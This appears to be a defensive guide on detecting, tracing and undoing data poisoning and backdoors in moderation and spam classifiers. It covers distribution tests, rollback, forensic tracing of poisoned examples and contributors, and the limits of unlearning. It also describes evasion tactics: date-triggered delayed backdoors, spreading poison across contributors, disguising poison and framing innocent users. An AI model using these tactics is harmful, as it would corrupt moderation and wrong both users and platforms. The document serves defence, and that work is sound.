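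A dark launch can't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger appears in the traffic during the test, or poison that affects the new and current models in the same way. It can also miss slow drift unless the team compares the new model with a frozen reference. Backtesting, which means running the model on older traffic, can cover topics that are currently rare, such as an election.

### Kaspersky's Wasserstein test

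A team can also compare all the scores from the old and new models, not just the verdicts. This can show that the new model gives some content higher scores, even if most of those scores are still below the removal threshold. Deciding how much change is normal is difficult.

Kaspersky's researchers first tried standard statistical tests, according to Securelist. With large samples, the tests found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data, because the tests were sensitive to tiny changes in the shape of the distribution. With smaller samples, they often found no difference, since the sample might not include any of the victim's emails.

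The researchers then turned to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. In its simplest form, it is the smallest average amount by which the scores in one sample have to change to match those in the other. For two samples of n scores each, sort both from lowest to highest and compare them in pairs:

W = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th lowest scores from the old and new models. Suppose 10 of 1,000 legitimate emails come from the victim, and poisoning raises their scores from 0.1 to 0.9 while all other scores stay the same. The distance is then 10 × 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.008.

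To find the normal range of distances, the researchers used models trained on clean data from different periods. They repeatedly sampled these models' predictions, a method called bootstrapping, and measured the distances between them. The range therefore accounted for ordinary changes in email traffic over time. They treated an update as suspicious if its distance from the old model fell outside this range.

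The test used only legitimate emails, so the sample could include the victim's real emails but not the attacker's imitations, which were labelled as spam. The test found no significant change in normal updates and detected the poisoned models except in the delayed attack, where the scores looked normal because no test email carried the marker's future date.

Securelist reports no distances or false alarm rates, so it is unclear how small a victim's share of email can be before the test misses an attack. If the victim sent one in 10,000 legitimate emails, the same rise in scores would produce a distance of only 0.00008, which could easily be within the normal range. Measured on the victim's emails alone, the distance would still be 0.8. A moderation team should therefore calculate the distance separately for important groups of posts. It should also check how individual posts' scores change,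 because the overall distribution stays the same if two groups of posts swap scores.

For delayed attacks, Securelist recommends auditing the data in detail for possible backdoors and testing the model's resistance to them. One such test would replace the dates in ordinary test emails with future ones and check whether the scores change. This would probably have exposed Kaspersky's marker, but only if the tester suspected that the date was the trigger.

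### Stopping the update and going back

Once the team suspects poisoning, it should stop releasing updates and stop training on new data, since the poisoned model's verdicts may become training labels. Bursztein advises platforms to prepare and test their response, including controls for delaying or halting processing and a list of whom to call.

The platform then returns to the last model it trusts, which may not be the previous one. If it has kept a year of weekly versions, it can test the middle version on the affected posts, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests are enough to find the version in which the error began, if the error persisted from then on. With gradual poisoning there may be no clear beginning, so the team has to choose a version from before the error rate started to rise.

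Returning to an older model also removes what the newer one has learned about new scams and slang. If the team is confident that the poison affects only one subset of posts, it can send those posts to human reviewers and keep the newer model for everything else. Otherwise, the older model is safer, and temporary rules can cover the most urgent new abuse.

### Tracing poison to the training data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, showed how to work backwards from one wrong decision to the training examples that caused it. Because deleting a single poisoned example rarely changes a verdict, their method tests groups:

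1. Sort the training examples into groups by how they would change the model's parameters.
2. Update the model to approximate the effect of deleting one group.
3. See whether the updated model is less inclined to make the wrong decision.
4. If it isn't, treat the group as innocent and set it aside.
5. Divide the remaining examples into new groups and repeat.

In one backdoor attack on an image classifier, the loss on the wrong verdict started at 0.09. Removing a clean group of training examples lowered it to 0.02, while removing a poisoned group raised it to 6.91. In every attack tested, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. A standard influence estimate scored below 69% on both measures for that first backdoor attack.

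Shan and colleagues also tested tracing against attackers who tried to disguise the poison as ordinary data. The disguise made tracing slightly less accurate but weakened the attack much more. These experiments used images and malware, not text, and the investigators had the complete training data.

If the method worked equally well on the 300 poisoned comments in the slice example, it would find about 290 of them and wrongly identify about five clean ones. After the platform deleted the 290, 20 of the 210 remaining comments with the phrase would be labelled abusive, or 9.5%, compared with 5% before the attack. That would probably be enough to repair the model. But five honest people might have written the five clean comments, so a match should not lead automatically to a ban.

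An investigation may begin with just one complaint, and *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs only one affected image to find poisoned training examples. It estimates how much each training example influenced the wrong verdict, then changes the image slightly, pairs it with a random label, and estimates the influence again. The influence of poisoned examples falls after nearly every change, while clean examples show no consistent pattern. The method led to the best repairs across three kinds of attack on image classifiers. A version for text would need other ways of altering an example, perhaps paraphrasing.

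### Tracing poison to its contributors

With good provenance records, the platform can look up who supplied each suspicious example. It can then check those contributors' other examples, including any that the tracing method missed.

In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case, in which several organisations train a model together without showing each other their data. Their method scores each contributor based on the training examples that pushed the model most strongly towards the wrong decision. They set the accusation threshold so that ordinary mistakes by clean models would implicate about 0.1% of honest contributors.

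The main experiments had ten contributors, and the attacker controlled between one and four of them. The table shows the share of malicious contributors that the method identified in attacks on an image classifier.

| Attack | One malicious | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger with wrong labels | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Wrong labels on one subgroup | 72.2% | 63.5% | 47.1% | 24.0% |
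| Subtle changes with correct labels, aimed at one image | 50.0% | 18.8% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger with correct labels | 35.3% | 26.1% | 16.0% | 0.2% |

An attacker can make tracing much harder by spreading the poison over several contributors, unless the trigger is obvious. For wrong labels on one subgroup, the case closest to a targeted attack on a moderation model, this reduced the success rate of tracing from 72% to 24%.

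The scores were more useful for ranking contributors than for accusing them. In the attack aimed at one image, one of the four malicious contributors ranked first every time, even when the threshold method identified none of them. A platform could use such a ranking to decide whom to investigate first.

A moderation platform may have a million contributors who each supply only a few examples. If its threshold for identifying poisoners wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, the platform would accuse about 1,000 innocent people in each investigation. It would also need other evidence, such as accounts that were created together or that repeatedly report the same people.

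Similar problems arise in federated learning, where people's devices train on their own data and send only model updates. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present a method for tracing malicious contributors. They found that defences used during training often had limited success when contributors' data differed greatly or many contributors were malicious. Posts from different communities on a platform also differ greatly.

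The person who benefits from poisoning isn't always the one who arranged it, because attackers may try to get an innocent person blamed. Bursztein describes many cases in which attackers gave fake engagement to legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get the content's owner penalised.

### Removing the effect of the poison

The most reliable repair is to delete all the poisoned data and retrain from a version of the model that was not trained on it. This is usually practical if the poison is in labelled comments used for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning needs far less computation than pretraining. Retraining a large language model from scratch because of a few hundred poisoned web pages is much harder to justify.

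Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen examples from a trained model without full retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight such methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training.

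None of the methods consistently matched retraining. They worked best against an attack meant to reduce general accuracy. Poison in 2.5% of the images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. The same method usually failed against targeted attacks, although the model remained accurate on other content. No method fully removed a backdoor from GPT-2.

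Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary ones do, and in a direction that clean data do not correct. Similarly, in the slice example, extra clean comments dilute the poison only if they contain the attacked phrase.

A common privacy test, which estimates whether a model was trained on a particular example, suggested that most of the repair methods had succeeded. A platform that relied on this test could release a model that was still poisoned. The team should test the post the model originally got wrong, similar posts, and versions with and without any suspected trigger.

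The results also vary with the attack and the amount of poison. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that one preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled examples, but not 5,000. An attacker can also prepare data that are hard to unlearn. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack that pushes the error of an approximate repair above its permitted limit, which forces the platform to retrain the model fully.

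Retraining can fail too if the platform has found only some of the poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tested image classifiers poisoned with a visible trigger. They varied the share of the poison that the defender had found from a single example to all of it. On average, retraining without the known poison restored the correct verdict on 40.7% of images with the trigger. Their method restored it on 93.7%, but reduced accuracy on other images by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

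This method looks for parameters that matter much more to the known poison than to the rest of the data, and weakens them. All the poisoned images share a trigger, so a few of them may be enough to find the parameters that respond to it. Retraining, by contrast, teaches the model the trigger again from the undetected poison.

The slice formula helps to explain when removing only some of the poison is enough. If the platform found and removed only half of the 300 poisoned comments in the slice example, 160 of the remaining 350 comments with the phrase (46%) would be labelled abusive. That is below half but still far above the original 5%. If the trigger were an invented phrase that no clean example contains, poison would still make up 100% of the slice after half of it was removed.

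The method of Schoepf and colleagues might work less well when the poison is tied to an ordinary phrase, because the same parameters also help the model judge honest comments that contain the phrase. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning techniques on images, including the older one this method builds on, and none succeeded against a subtler attack. For a moderation classifier, searching carefully for the remaining poison and then fully retraining seems safer than relying on unlearning alone.

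The list of suspicious examples will probably include some clean ones. Li and colleagues found that some unlearning methods then lost a lot of accuracy, while retraining from scratch worked surprisingly well. But if many of the wrongly deleted comments come from one dialect, the repaired model may judge that dialect less accurately, so the team should repeat the slice tests before release.

Comments with false labels can also be relabeled correctly and kept in the data. In the slice example, however, changing all 300 labels to "permitted" would leave 10 abusive comments out of 500, or 2%, compared with 5% before the attack. Deleting those 300 comments would bring the data closer to their original state.

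### Appeals and wrongly removed posts

Users whose posts are removed may notice poisoning before any test detects it. Suppose users write 950 permitted posts containing the attacked phrase each week. If poisoning raises the model's error rate on these posts from 2% to 10%, wrongful removals rise from 19 to 95 a week. If one in ten of the affected users appeals and wins, successful appeals rise from about two a week to nine or ten.

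An alert set at six successful appeals would catch this increase in the first week about 91% of the time, with a false alarm in about 1% of normal weeks. But the platform has to count successful appeals separately for each phrase or topic, because eight more would go unnoticed among thousands of appeals about everything else.

Appeals are much less useful for detecting false negatives, because people whose abusive posts stay online have no reason to appeal. Their victims may report the posts, though, so a rise in upheld reports about one kind of content is the equivalent warning.

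Attackers could also submit false appeals to make a good model look poisoned. Rose and colleagues assume that people who report wrong decisions are honest, but note that a malicious reporter could try to incriminate an innocent contributor. A reviewer should therefore confirm that the decisions were wrong before the platform rolls back a model or investigates anyone.

Once the platform has repaired the model, it shouldn't wait for the nine in ten authors who haven't appealed to do so. It can run the repaired model on all the posts the poisoned version removed. In the example, this would restore about 76 posts for each week of the attack, assuming the repaired model still gets the original 19 wrong. Reviewers could find some of those 19 by checking a sample of the posts the repaired model would still remove.

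If the attack caused false negatives, the platform has to recheck the posts that the poisoned model permitted. Permitted posts usually far outnumber removed ones, so it makes sense to start with the affected slice and the posts that are still getting many views. The platform also has to recheck user reports that it rejected based on the model's output.

Restoring a post doesn't undo every effect of its removal. If an account was suspended after three violations and one of them was false, the platform has to remove that violation and reconsider the suspension. A post about a demonstration is also of little use if it reappears two weeks after the event. The platform should tell affected users that it made a mistake, which penalties it has cancelled, and how to report any that remain. It doesn't need to describe the trigger or how investigators found it, since this could help the next attacker.

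### Records needed for a repair

A platform can do this work only if it kept the right records before the attack. The table lists the minimum.

| Record | Use in a repair |
|---|---|
| Each training example, with its label, weight, source, date and policy version | Find everything a suspicious contributor supplied |
| Any model version whose verdict produced or influenced the label | Find false labels created by the poisoned model |
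| Each model version, with its exact training data, settings and removal threshold | Go back to an earlier model, find when the error began, and retrain |
| Each moderation decision, with the post, model version, score and resulting penalties | Find and correct the affected decisions |
| Removed posts, for a limited time | Restore wrongly removed posts |

Platforms can easily overlook the link between labels and the model versions that produced them. Deleting the original poisoned comments may not be enough, because the platform also has to remove the false labels that the model itself produced, as in the earlier retraining example.

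Keeping all this data for a long time conflicts with users' privacy, and the platform may be legally required to delete some of it. Rose and colleagues propose saving the model at several points during training, along with a compressed record of how each example would have changed the model at those points. Investigators can then trace a wrong decision even if the contributor has since deleted the original data. They can't read or restore the deleted comment from the compressed record.

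The retention period also limits which attacks a platform can investigate. A platform that deletes all its training records after six months can't trace a marker that becomes active after a year.
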